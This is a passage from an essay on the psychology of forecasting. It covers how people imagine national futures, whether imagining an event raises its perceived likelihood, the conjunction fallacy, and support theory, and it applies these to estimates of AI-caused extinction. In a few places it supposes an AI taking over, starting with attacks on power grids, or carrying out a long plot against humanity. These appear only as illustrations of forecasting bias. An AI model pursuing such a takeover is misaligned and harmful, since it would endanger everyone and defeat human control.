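How the questions were asked may explain part of this. Shrikanth and colleagues asked for worries and hopes separately, so everyone had to try to think of both. Yao and colleagues let people write whatever came to mind and judge it afterwards. Separate lists come closer to testing what people can imagine, because an open list also depends on what they expect or care about. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Mert and colleagues also asked without mentioning good or bad and still found that Americans were negative about their country.

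The wording of a question affects how positive people's answers about the past are. When Yao and colleagues asked Americans for events that shaped the nation, 66% of the answers were positive. When they asked for events from the last year and from ten or more years ago, only 28% were. They didn't vary the question about the future, so their experiment can't show how much wording matters there.

Across both countries, people over 60 rated 71% of future events as positive, against 66% for people aged 20 to 39. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a review article, reports that people in Western countries tend to be hopeful about their own future and gloomy about their country's, regardless of age. The five-point difference is only weak evidence against that.

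The difference between countries is much larger. Deng and colleagues found that Chinese participants were balanced about both their own future and China's, and Yao and colleagues found them strongly positive about China's. A Chinese participant who describes both futures side by side may feel she ought to be as hopeful about her country as about herself. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* by randomly assigning each person to think about only one of the two. Their participants, 226 students at Peking University and 220 other adults, described one specific event for next week, one for next year and one for 10 to 15 years ahead, and rated each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

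For the most distant event, students rated their country's future 5.67 on average and their own 5.36. The other adults rated them 5.79 and 5.74. Neither sample showed a reliable difference between personal and national events at any distance, and both rated the next year and the next decade or so more highly than the next week. The study took place in 2020, during the pandemic that seems to have made the British and American answers more negative.

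Each person described only one event per date, so these ratings measure how pleasant the imagined events were, not how easily people could have imagined more good or bad ones. Wang and colleagues also admit that their design may have reduced the pressure to sound patriotic without removing it, and that some participants may have censored themselves. That could explain some of the Chinese optimism, but it can't explain why Americans are optimistic about their own futures and pessimistic about their country's. Researchers have also found this pessimism about the national future in Turkey, so it isn't purely Western.

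### Why a country's future looks worse

News coverage is the most obvious possible cause. The availability heuristic predicts that people who remember many reports of wars and shootings will think of bad events first when they think about their country. Official Chinese outlets, by contrast, tend to present events reassuringly. *Why do Americans foresee a grim future for their country?*, a study by Mert and Wang, links American pessimism to negative news and to a low opinion of how the country is doing.

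Peña and Rajaram, in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*, tested whether seeing examples could change the balance between people's worries and hopes. Students at Stony Brook University in New York spent two minutes rating statements about the future, such as "improvement in healthcare initiatives" or "food shortage", and then had five minutes each to list worries and hopes for the United States. In the largest of the four experiments, with 498 students, they listed an average of 6.46 worries and 5.44 hopes after good examples, 6.23 and 4.93 after bad ones, and 5.54 and 4.80 after neutral ones. Worries outnumbered hopes in every case, and the size of the gap didn't depend reliably on the examples. In two smaller experiments, telling students that the examples came from their peers made no clear difference either.

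Peña and Rajaram take this as evidence against the news explanation, which predicts that good examples should make good events easier to think of. That is fair if the explanation is about what a person saw most recently, but ten short statements are a weak test of the effect of years of headlines. They prefer the idea that people draw on a cultural script, a shared picture of what normally happens to nations, in which war and conflict recur. But as they point out, people may learn such a script from the news, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

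Talking about the future may influence what people imagine more than reading about it does. Li and Szpunar (2020) reported in a conference abstract, *Collective Future Thinking*, that people came up with more worries about their country when they discussed its future with others.

Dissatisfaction with the present is another possible explanation. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how things were going in their country, and 59% thought its best years were behind it. In earlier research, Chinese participants said they were broadly satisfied with their country even at the height of the pandemic, and French people who saw their government as failing imagined a darker future for France. These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't establish cause, since people who expect their country to decline will probably also say they are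 dissatisfied with it now. American pessimism also varies by topic. According to Axios' *America approaches 250 with its best days in doubt* (2026), race relations were the only major subject on which Pew found no clear pessimistic majority about 2050, with 50% expecting improvement.

A third explanation is that people have more control over their own careers and marriages than over a war. Wang and colleagues asked their participants how far they or their country controlled each event, as opposed to someone else or nobody. Students who thought China had more control described better events for it, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among the other adults the correlation was 0.03, and for personal futures it was about 0.1 in both samples. These results give the explanation little support, at least in China, although studies in Western countries have found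 a stronger connection.

"Dialectical thinking", a readiness to accept contradictions and expect change, is unlikely to explain why the Chinese were more optimistic than the Americans. Yao and colleagues also tested this idea and found that the Chinese scored higher on dialectical thinking. But within the Chinese sample, people with higher scores listed slightly *fewer* positive events for China's future, and among Americans the scores made no difference.

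Familiarity may help as well. *Autobiographical Memory and Its Role in Collective Cognition* (Szpunar, 2026) summarises four studies in which memories of tangible experiences with a neighbourhood, workplace or nation led people to expect better things for it. Most people know their workplace from being there and their country largely from news and history lessons, which would help explain why they expect worse for their country. The summary is a short conference abstract without figures, so this explanation is tentative.

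### From national events to human extinction

None of these explanations is firmly established, but the pattern itself counts against the view that people imagine ruin easily simply because it is physically more probable. The second law of thermodynamics is the same in Beijing as in New York, and it applies to a person's life as much as to a country. On that view, people's own futures should, if anything, look worse than their country's, because everyone dies and a country may last for centuries. Yet before the pandemic Americans listed more good events than bad for themselves. Physics might still bias everyone's imagination slightly towards disaster, but culture, subject and circumstances can evidently cancel or reverse that bias.

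Kelly could reply that he was writing about good futures unlike anything that has existed, while a personal future is full of weddings, promotions and grandchildren, which people have seen many times. A list of familiar events can't show whether a transformed world is hard to picture. The same limit applies to bad futures. The worries in these studies are things like recessions, shootings and elections, most of them setbacks that a country survives, and a person who can list six of those may have no clear idea of how humanity could die out.

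The lists also don't include probabilities. Someone might write down a civil war that she thinks has a 2% chance and a new railway that she considers almost certain, and the researchers would count one bad event and one good one. Yamashiro and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't separate events people expect from events that come to mind for other reasons. The counts do partly reflect a person's outlook. People who listed a larger share of good events in their national future were also more hopeful about it, with correlations of 0.33 in 2020 and 0.47 in 2022. But the counts don't show whether that outlook is right. Britons who struggled to list good events for Britain in the spring of 2020 may have been judging the coming year sensibly.

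*What could be?*, a study of how people imagine the future of society, grouped participants by how desirable, beneficial, innovative and possible they thought their imagined futures were. One group rated their futures highly on all four. A second described undesirable futures, which they rated as neither likely nor unlikely, and a third was ambivalent. So some people can imagine a much better society and think it possible, while others imagine a bad one without expecting it to happen. But the study doesn't show whether the same person would find a good future or a bad one easier to imagine, because it grouped people by the future they came up with.

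To test which AI futures people find easier to imagine, researchers could give each participant a minute to list good things AI might bring and another minute to list bad things. They would then have to repeat the exercise for much larger outcomes, such as human extinction or a world without poverty, because a person who easily lists new medicines and lost jobs may find both of these equally hard to describe.

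## Whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely

To test claim (b), that people give an event a higher probability when they find it easy to imagine, researchers have to assign people events to imagine. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election of 1976, before the vote took place. The students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the students who imagined Ford winning did.

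In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss records they predicted. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, and this made no difference. Carroll's results suggest that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, whereas earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event has this effect because people come up with causes for it.

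These studies compared people who imagined one outcome with people who imagined its opposite. The two groups gave different estimates of likelihood, but the comparison doesn't show how much imagining an outcome changed either group's estimate.

Other experiments asked people about their own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1982 experiment in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. In a 1983 study by Craig Anderson, the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it.

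Results about people's own actions are harder to interpret than Carroll's. Someone who imagines giving blood may then decide to give it, which would make her higher estimate correct. The homeowners did buy more cable television. Picturing an election result or an epidemic doesn't cause it, so experiments on such events are a better test of whether imagination distorts an estimate.

Sherman and his colleagues also wanted to know what happens when people try to picture an event and fail. In their experiment, published in 1985, people imagined catching a disease that was either easy or hard to picture. Most people can picture having a headache, for example, but few can picture having an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if it was easy to picture, and less likely if it was hard to picture.

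If this result holds for larger events, trying and failing to imagine a future makes it seem less likely. Kevin Kelly thinks people can hardly picture a future they would want, so asking them to try might make them more pessimistic. Jacob Coxon finds it hard to convey how AI would end humanity, so a listener who tries and fails to picture it may also conclude that it won't happen.

### Imagining the same event several times

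People who worry about a disaster usually picture it more than once. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of this repetition on 30 students at Boston University. Each student listed 110 people, 110 places and 110 objects from their own life, and the researchers combined items from the lists at random. One combination might be a cousin, a particular swimming pool and an umbrella. For each combination, the student had 12.5 seconds to imagine an event in the next five years. Thirty of the events had to be pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral.

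The next day, the students imagined half of these events three more times. After a short break, they went through all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 (very implausible) to 5 (very plausible).

| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as *d*, the average difference divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was 0.72 for positive events and 0.89 for negative ones. The small rise for neutral events could be due to chance.

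Repeatedly imagining the emotional events raised their plausibility only to the level of the neutral ones, but that could still be a distortion. Half of the students estimated what their daily lives would be like over the next five years, and they expected 44% of their experiences to be neutral and only 18% negative. If they were right, they had good reason to find the unpleasant events less plausible at first, and repetition removed a justified difference.

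The experiment is a limited test of claim (b). Students had already imagined every event on the first day, so the experiment compared imagining an event twice with imagining it five times. Szpunar and Schacter also asked about plausibility instead of probability, because they feared that students would rate the likelihood of all such odd, specific events close to zero.

Ease of imagining may not fully explain the effect either. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more tended to report larger rises in ease (a correlation of 0.42) and detail (0.38), but the rise in plausibility correlated most strongly with how arousing the events felt (0.59). These correlations can't show which change caused which.

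*Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a later experiment with 22 people, again found that people rated events as more plausible when they had imagined them often (2.93 against 2.60). Imagination also affects beliefs about the past. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, found that in 11 of 17 valid tests, people became more confident that a childhood event had happened after they imagined it, though only a minority of participants changed their ratings.

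Repetition had no such effect when people imagined something they already cared about. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, asked 187 students to list their personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve the most important ones. One group then imagined achieving nine of these goals, three times each, for 15 seconds each time. Others imagined unrelated pleasant events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Imagining success did not make the goals seem more likely. One possible reason is that the students had already thought about their goals many times, so another 45 seconds on each added little, whereas the odd meetings in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment were new to everyone.

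It's therefore hard to say how repetition affects someone like Thomas Larsen, who works on AI scenarios for a living. He has probably pictured disasters far more often than most people, and disasters are certainly emotional. But he has also had years to think about how likely they are, which makes him more like the students with their goals.

### Vivid images without higher estimates

Two experiments at the University of Bergen found no effect of imagining a disaster. Both were preregistered: the researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they could not later choose whichever analysis gave a result. The first, reported in *A Terrible Future* (Bø and Wolff, 2019), divided 277 people into four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a foreign holiday and hearing explosions and shooting. Another imagined that this had happened on a past trip,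 a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and the last did no exercise. The groups did not differ in how risky they thought terror attacks abroad were.

Bø and Wolff suspected that terrorism was already so vivid that imagining it added nothing. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), they turned to climate change, which people tend to find abstract. Half of their 170 participants imagined personal episodes, such as driving into a flooded road or bathing in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The other half thought about how often floods and extreme temperatures might occur. The two groups' ratings of their personal risk did not differ reliably. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who imagined episodes gave average ratings of 4.75 for floods and 6.16 for extreme temperatures, compared with 4.89 and 6.07 in the other group.

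The researchers also wanted to know whether imagining matters more when an event is hard to picture. After a pilot survey of 840 tourists, they chose floods as the hard case and extreme temperatures as the easy one. But participants in the main experiment found both equally easy to imagine, with an average rating of 4.93 for each, so the experiment could not answer that question.

This is weaker evidence against claim (b) than it looks, because claim (b) is about probability and Bø and Wolff measured risk more broadly. One question was "How risky is it if you experience more floods" in the future. Since the floods are taken as given, the answers mainly measure how bad people think they would be. Bø and Wolff chose this broader measure because people often judge a risk by its severity and neglect its probability. They cite an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues that did ask about the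 probability of environmental problems and found that imagining them had an effect.

The climate experiment could also easily have missed a small effect. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a *d* of 0.5, and with 85 people in each group they had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. Participants who imagined an episode reported only slightly more vivid thoughts than the others, 5.51 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated the overall risk from climate change at about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

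In *Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks*, people who thought about themselves in old age gave higher estimates of the risk of age-related diseases but not of COVID-19. A similar ceiling may explain the difference, because they probably overestimated the risk of COVID-19 already.

### Imagining an infection at dinner

*Imagining a Personalized Scenario Selectively Increases Perceived Risk of Viral Transmission* (Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues, 2021) reports a study done during the pandemic that combined imagination with facts about the actual risk. The 546 American participants first rated how risky 15 everyday activities were. Some then chose four friends or relatives and imagined having them to dinner, after which the participant caught the virus and one of the guests went to hospital. Others imagined the same story about a fictional character, or an unrelated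 story about sick rabbits.

Everyone then guessed the chance that at least one person was infected at gatherings of different sizes in their own area, and saw the correct answer. If 1.6% of people are infected, for instance, a gathering of 25 has about a 33% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.016)²⁵ ≈ 0.33

One to three weeks later, people over 60 who had imagined their own dinner saw more risk in everyday activities than those in the other groups. Younger adults showed no such effect. Bulley and Schacter, in *Risks, real and imagined*, a commentary on the experiment, point out that no group did the imagining without the guessing game, so the effect may have needed both. The exercise led older people to look up more information about local risk, but it didn't make their estimates more accurate, so they may have become more cautious regardless of the real danger.

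*Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 735 people, that aimed to bring perceived risk closer to actual risk. People changed their views most when the correct figures surprised them, and imagining a COVID-19 scenario beforehand strengthened this effect. The changes lasted for one to three weeks. Imagination seems to have made people take the figures more seriously here, which is different from making them afraid of whatever they picture.

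There are no correct figures on extinction to show people, so someone who imagines it vividly gets the emotional effect without the correction that followed in these experiments.

Together, the experiments support a limited form of claim (b). Imagining an event can make it seem more likely or more plausible, especially when the event is new to the person and stirs some emotion. The effect is much less dependable for familiar dangers and for goals people have already thought about. None of these experiments asked people to imagine human extinction or a greatly improved world, so it is very uncertain whether the results apply to either.

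### Whether bad events gain more than good ones

If imagining good and bad events made both seem more likely by the same amount, a comparison of catastrophe with a good future might still be sound. In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, repeated imagining raised ratings by 0.50 points for negative events and 0.34 for positive ones. But the negative events started lower and had more room to rise, and both kinds ended at almost the same level.

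Bilgin (2012), in *Losses loom more likely than gains*, found a clearer difference. In five experiments, people judged losses more likely than equally probable gains. If a coin toss wins or loses you $50, each result has a 50% chance, but on Bilgin's account the loss would feel a little more likely, because losses attract attention and people go on to imagine them. This is close to the whole chain from claim (a) to claim (b), since people picture the bad outcome more readily and then give it a higher probability. However, a gamble with known odds is very different from a forecast about the next century.

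An event's severity may also affect how likely it seems. In a 2009 study, Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed people an explicit display of an event's probability, and people judged the event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were nearly neutral. The researchers thought people were allowing for the fact that underestimating a serious danger is usually worse than overestimating it, rather than responding to vivid imagery.

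To illustrate their explanation, suppose your evidence puts the chance of an accident between 0% and 10%, with every value equally credible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, your best single estimate is 5%. If each point of underestimation is four times as bad as a point of overestimation, your best estimate is 8%, because you should then accept only a one in five chance that the true value is higher. Someone who says 8% may know that 5% is the middle of the range. Some high estimates of the chance of extinction could be warnings of this sort, although the experiment used an event that people could do something about, and most people have little influence over whether humanity survives.

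*The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* suggests that negative feelings and stress explain the link between mental images and perceived risk. Volunteers read about risks such as ignoring a persistent medical problem. Some wrote down three bad things that could follow, while others did simple sums. Positive images can lower perceived risk. Bulley and Schacter mention a study by Karl and colleagues in which people who imagined a pleasant trip thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* notes that researchers have paid less attention to positive images of this kind. The evidence about imagined dangers is therefore better than the evidence about imagined successes.

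There is also a good deal of evidence that people err towards optimism. Wishful thinking is the tendency to consider an outcome more likely because one wants it, and personal optimism is the belief that one's own future will be better than other people's. Bulley and Schacter report that most people think they are less likely than average to have a heart attack or be robbed. This bias is particularly strong in older adults, possibly because they are less inclined to change their minds when they get bad news.

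Some of this apparent optimism may be correct. If a tenth of the population runs most of the risk of robbery, the other nine-tenths are safer than average. Believing that they are safer than others can't lower people's estimates of the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill everybody. Wishful thinking still could, since few people want extinction.

Bilgin's experiments suggest that a forecaster who thinks of the future as a gamble will give too much weight to the loss. Wishful thinking has the opposite effect. Nobody has compared the size of the two effects for events on this scale, so these findings don't provide a single correction for forecasts of doom.

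### Which availability effects have replicated

Many well-known results in psychology have been hard to repeat, but Tversky and Kahneman's letter task, which tests availability, has been repeated successfully. They asked people whether letters such as R appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. R is more common in third place, but more than two-thirds of the participants chose the start, because it's much easier to think of "rope" than "park" when looking for an R. In 2016 Ebersole and colleagues repeated the task with about 2,900 people as part of Many Labs 3, a large replication project, and found the same error, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.50.

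A separate finding, known as ease of retrieval, has a much worse record. In the original 1991 experiments, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. The people who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled twelve. Schwarz's explanation was that people found it hard to think of twelve examples and took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

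Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* describes attempts to replicate this. Yeager and colleagues repeated twelve experiments with a large national sample, and only the assertiveness experiment failed. The first preregistered direct replication, by Groncki and colleagues, also failed. But Weingarten and Hutchinson combined many published and unpublished studies and found a moderate effect (*d* of about 0.4) after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

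Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, argues that this correction was too weak. Seven of the data points came from samples of fewer than ten people and strongly influenced the result. The blog's analysis of published studies puts the average effect close to zero. About 83% of those studies reported a significant result, though the blog estimates that only about 8% of all such tests should produce one. The blogger says he doubted the effect beforehand, and his analysis still leaves some results that may be real, such as people judging a shop's prices by how easily they can recall cheap products. But the failure in a large sample is hard to explain if the general effect is moderate.

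This isn't a failure of the availability heuristic as a whole. In the letter task, people could go wrong simply because they find more words that start with R, whether or not they notice how easy the search felt. The assertiveness experiment separates the number of examples from the feeling of ease, because the people who listed more examples found the task harder. Among them, a person who judges by the number of examples will say she is assertive, while a person who judges by how hard the task felt will say she isn't.

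In the imagination experiments, people pictured one event rather than counting examples. Carroll's result requires only that they pictured it. Sherman's result depends more on how difficult the picturing felt, because people seem to have taken their difficulty in picturing a disease as a reason to think it unlikely. The replication failures therefore cast more doubt on the claim that a future seems less likely when it is hard to imagine than on the claim that it seems more likely when it is easy to imagine.

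### Disasters that nobody remembers

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now expects AI to kill everyone, used the availability heuristic to argue that people probably underrate the risk of extinction. He reasons from how people respond to floods, citing the flood-plain managers in Kates's study and people who refuse flood insurance even when the government sells it far below its fair price. Dams and levees make matters worse because they prevent small floods and give people a false sense of security. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

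Yudkowsky concludes that people don't infer from small hazards that large ones are possible. They assume that hazards can't get worse than the worst they have experienced. Since humanity has never been through an extinction, he thinks people may tend to underestimate the risk of one.

His argument is strongest for disasters that people judge by searching their memories. But people can also picture what they have never experienced, as Carroll's students did, and novels, films and news reports give them plenty of material. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), suggest that people who have just watched a film about killer robots, or who repeatedly see headlines about extinction, may think AI more dangerous. They add that a film showing AI in a very good light, or constant advertising from companies about how safe their products are,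 could make people too relaxed. They did not test these predictions. They also accept Yudkowsky's point that nobody can recall an extinction.

Research on other subjects shows that the media can change people's estimates. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes an experiment in which Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch different television programmes. Those who saw the most frequent and vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic, who counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors about causes of death correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting, at 0.85 and 0.89. Fiction and selective reporting should not have this much influence if only memories of real events mattered.

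Another finding he cites also complicates his conclusion. In the 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. If extinction is a rare event and people treat it like other rare causes of death, they will overestimate its probability. Even someone who has never seen a disaster film might do this, because people may find very small numbers hard to use.

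An experiment could randomly assign people to watch a film about human extinction, a film about a much better future, or something unrelated, then ask them how likely they think each future is, both immediately and some weeks later. If the extinction film raised estimates of the chance of extinction, fiction would be supplying some of the images of extinction that people otherwise lack. Yudkowsky could still be right that people underestimate the risk, because even the raised estimates might be too low.

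Researchers could test whether missing memories or vivid fiction has more influence by asking people how likely large asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions are. Nobody alive has experienced either, and scientists can estimate the frequency of both from physical traces, but film-makers have given asteroids far more attention. If people put the chance of both well below the scientific estimates, by a similar factor, that would favour Yudkowsky's view that people neglect what they can't remember. If they overrated asteroids and underrated supervolcanoes, fiction would be the better explanation. If they overrated both equally, the most likely cause would be their trouble with very small numbers.

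## How detailed stories and lists of causes change a forecast

Thomas Larsen's picture of a deadly virus was a very short story, and published forecasts often tell much longer ones. Each added event can make a story easier to picture, but it can't make the story more probable. This follows from the *conjunction rule*. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. An AI takeover that starts with an attack on power grids can't be more probable than an AI takeover that starts in any way at all.

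People nevertheless often rate the longer story as more probable, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman tested for it in forecasts (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people estimated the chance of an event alone, while others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause.

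| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (accompanying event: a Soviet invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (accompanying event: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

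The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. The professionals thought an invasion and a suspension of relations together were more than three times as likely as a suspension for any reason, although an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. If an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and would lead to a suspension of relations 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%. A forecaster who starts from 40% and adjusts downwards may stop too soon.

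A detail has this effect mainly when it helps to explain the outcome. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a Mr F, picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. In similar problems, a motive or cause raised estimates most when it was plausible but hadn't already occurred to people. This may be why the rise in oil prices had a smaller effect than the invasion of Poland, since anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will probably think of prices anyway.

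No forecaster in the Istanbul experiment saw both versions of a question, so someone who had forgotten about Poland might have learned something from the reminder and rightly become more worried about relations between the superpowers. The two averages are inconsistent, but 0.14% may have been too low rather than 0.47% too high. Forgetfulness can't explain the answers about Mr F, though, because those students saw both statements together.

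The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages wasn't enough in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey. They asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, and 65% gave the second group the higher figure. A forecaster can still try asking in how many of 100 possible futures humanity dies out, and in how many of those a virus is the cause. This makes it easier to notice that the second number can't exceed the first, but it doesn't help estimate either one.

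Detailed stories can also make success look too likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan working, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. People tend to overlook the 40% chance of failure because each way of failing looks unlikely on its own. This error inflates the apparent odds of a good future that depends on a long plan, as well as those of a story in which an AI carries out a long plot against humanity.

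### Splitting an outcome into causes

The conjunction rule applies to a story that follows one path. Forecasters also list different paths to the same outcome, and a list can change an estimate even when it adds no new information. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by assuming that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability.

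In the theory, each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Splitting a description into named parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases its support. For example, if a person gives "humanity dies out this century" a support of 1 and "humanity survives" a support of 9, she puts the chance of extinction at 1/10, or 10%. If splitting extinction into AI, an engineered virus, nuclear war and other causes raises its support to 2, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If splitting survival into stagnation, slow progress, recovery from a disaster and great improvement instead doubles survival's support to 18, her estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

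The theory predicts that, all else equal, people who read long lists of dangers will give higher estimates of catastrophe than people who read long lists of ways to survive. A survey that lists five kinds of catastrophe but only one kind of success would tilt the answers towards catastrophe. But the theory doesn't imply that forecasts of catastrophe are generally too high.

When people judge only two possibilities, the theory predicts that their probabilities will add up to 100%. When they judge three or more separately, the total should usually be higher, because they consider a specific description of each possibility but group its alternatives together.

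The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, as Bryan Caplan describes at Econlib (2006). Clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full story about how each might come about. Tetlock had political experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

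One could correct such answers by dividing each by 1.58, turning a 40% chance into about 25%. But that assumes the stories inflated every estimate in the same proportion, and vivid stories may well have inflated some more than others.

Caplan also reports that the exercise made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which is wrong whatever happened to Canada. Canada did stay together, but supporters of Quebec independence lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, so a fairly high estimate of the risk wasn't foolish.

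The exercise most misled subject specialists whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", meaning open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. Foxes are normally the better forecasters, as Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, but "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, were misled less because they dismissed the odd scenarios. AI researchers who spend their days exploring possible disasters may resemble these foxes, though Tetlock's experiments were about Canada and Japan. Someone who writes detailed utopias would run the same risk of being misled.

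Scenarios are still useful. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) distinguishes scenario planning from forecasting. Planners imagine several futures to prepare for situations without a clear precedent, while forecasters give specific events a probability. The futurist Herman Kahn called the benefit of scenario planning "ersatz experience". A government could learn a great deal from rehearsing an AI disaster, even if the rehearsal made its officials worse at judging how likely the disaster was.

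### When a list lowers the estimate

A list can also make people neglect whatever it omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that wouldn't start. It had branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed some of the named branches, people should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems". They added only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

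Anyone who judges the risk of extinction from a short list of causes will therefore tend to underestimate the causes that aren't on it. Nate Soares thinks an AI would use methods beyond human imagination, which would all fall under "other" on a fault tree. But unforeseen ways to prevent a catastrophe would also fall under "other", so someone who lists only the known ones may underestimate the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

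Even a complete list can lower an estimate if it gives a number for each cause. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea, another about seven kinds without separate probabilities, and a third about the same seven with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Participants then marked how likely the infection seemed on a line without numbers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

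| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea, 58% | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds, no separate probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds, each with its probability | 47.9 |

Naming the seven causes made the infection seem more likely, as support theory predicts. When people also saw the probability of each cause, they judged the infection less likely than people who read about a single cause did, although all three groups had just read the same total probability. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that each small number makes people think of reasons why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than to adding.

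In a further experiment, one group read that a medicine causes headaches in 70% of users through one protein. A second group read that it also causes headaches in another 0.001% through a second protein. The second group read about a very slightly higher risk but rated a headache as less likely, at 6.92 out of 10 against 7.52. The effect also appeared with a benefit. People told that a spice had a 70% chance of boosting the immune system thought the boost less likely if the researchers split the 70% among six proteins.

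These participants judged how large a known probability felt, but someone forecasting extinction doesn't know the total probability. The experiments are still relevant to how forecasters present their results. A report that names ten routes to an AI catastrophe may frighten readers more than one that names the same ten with a 1% chance each, even if both authors would give the routes the same probabilities.

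A story about failure may also have no effect, particularly one about a person's own plans. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe pessimistic scenarios for tasks they had to finish, and then to predict when they would finish them. People disregarded the scenarios, so their predictions barely changed. It is an open question whether AI developers do the same with pessimistic scenarios about their own safety plans. They have the same reasons as anyone else to believe in their own plans, but a dangerous AI is a much less familiar kind of failure than a missed deadline.

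### What headlines about extinction change

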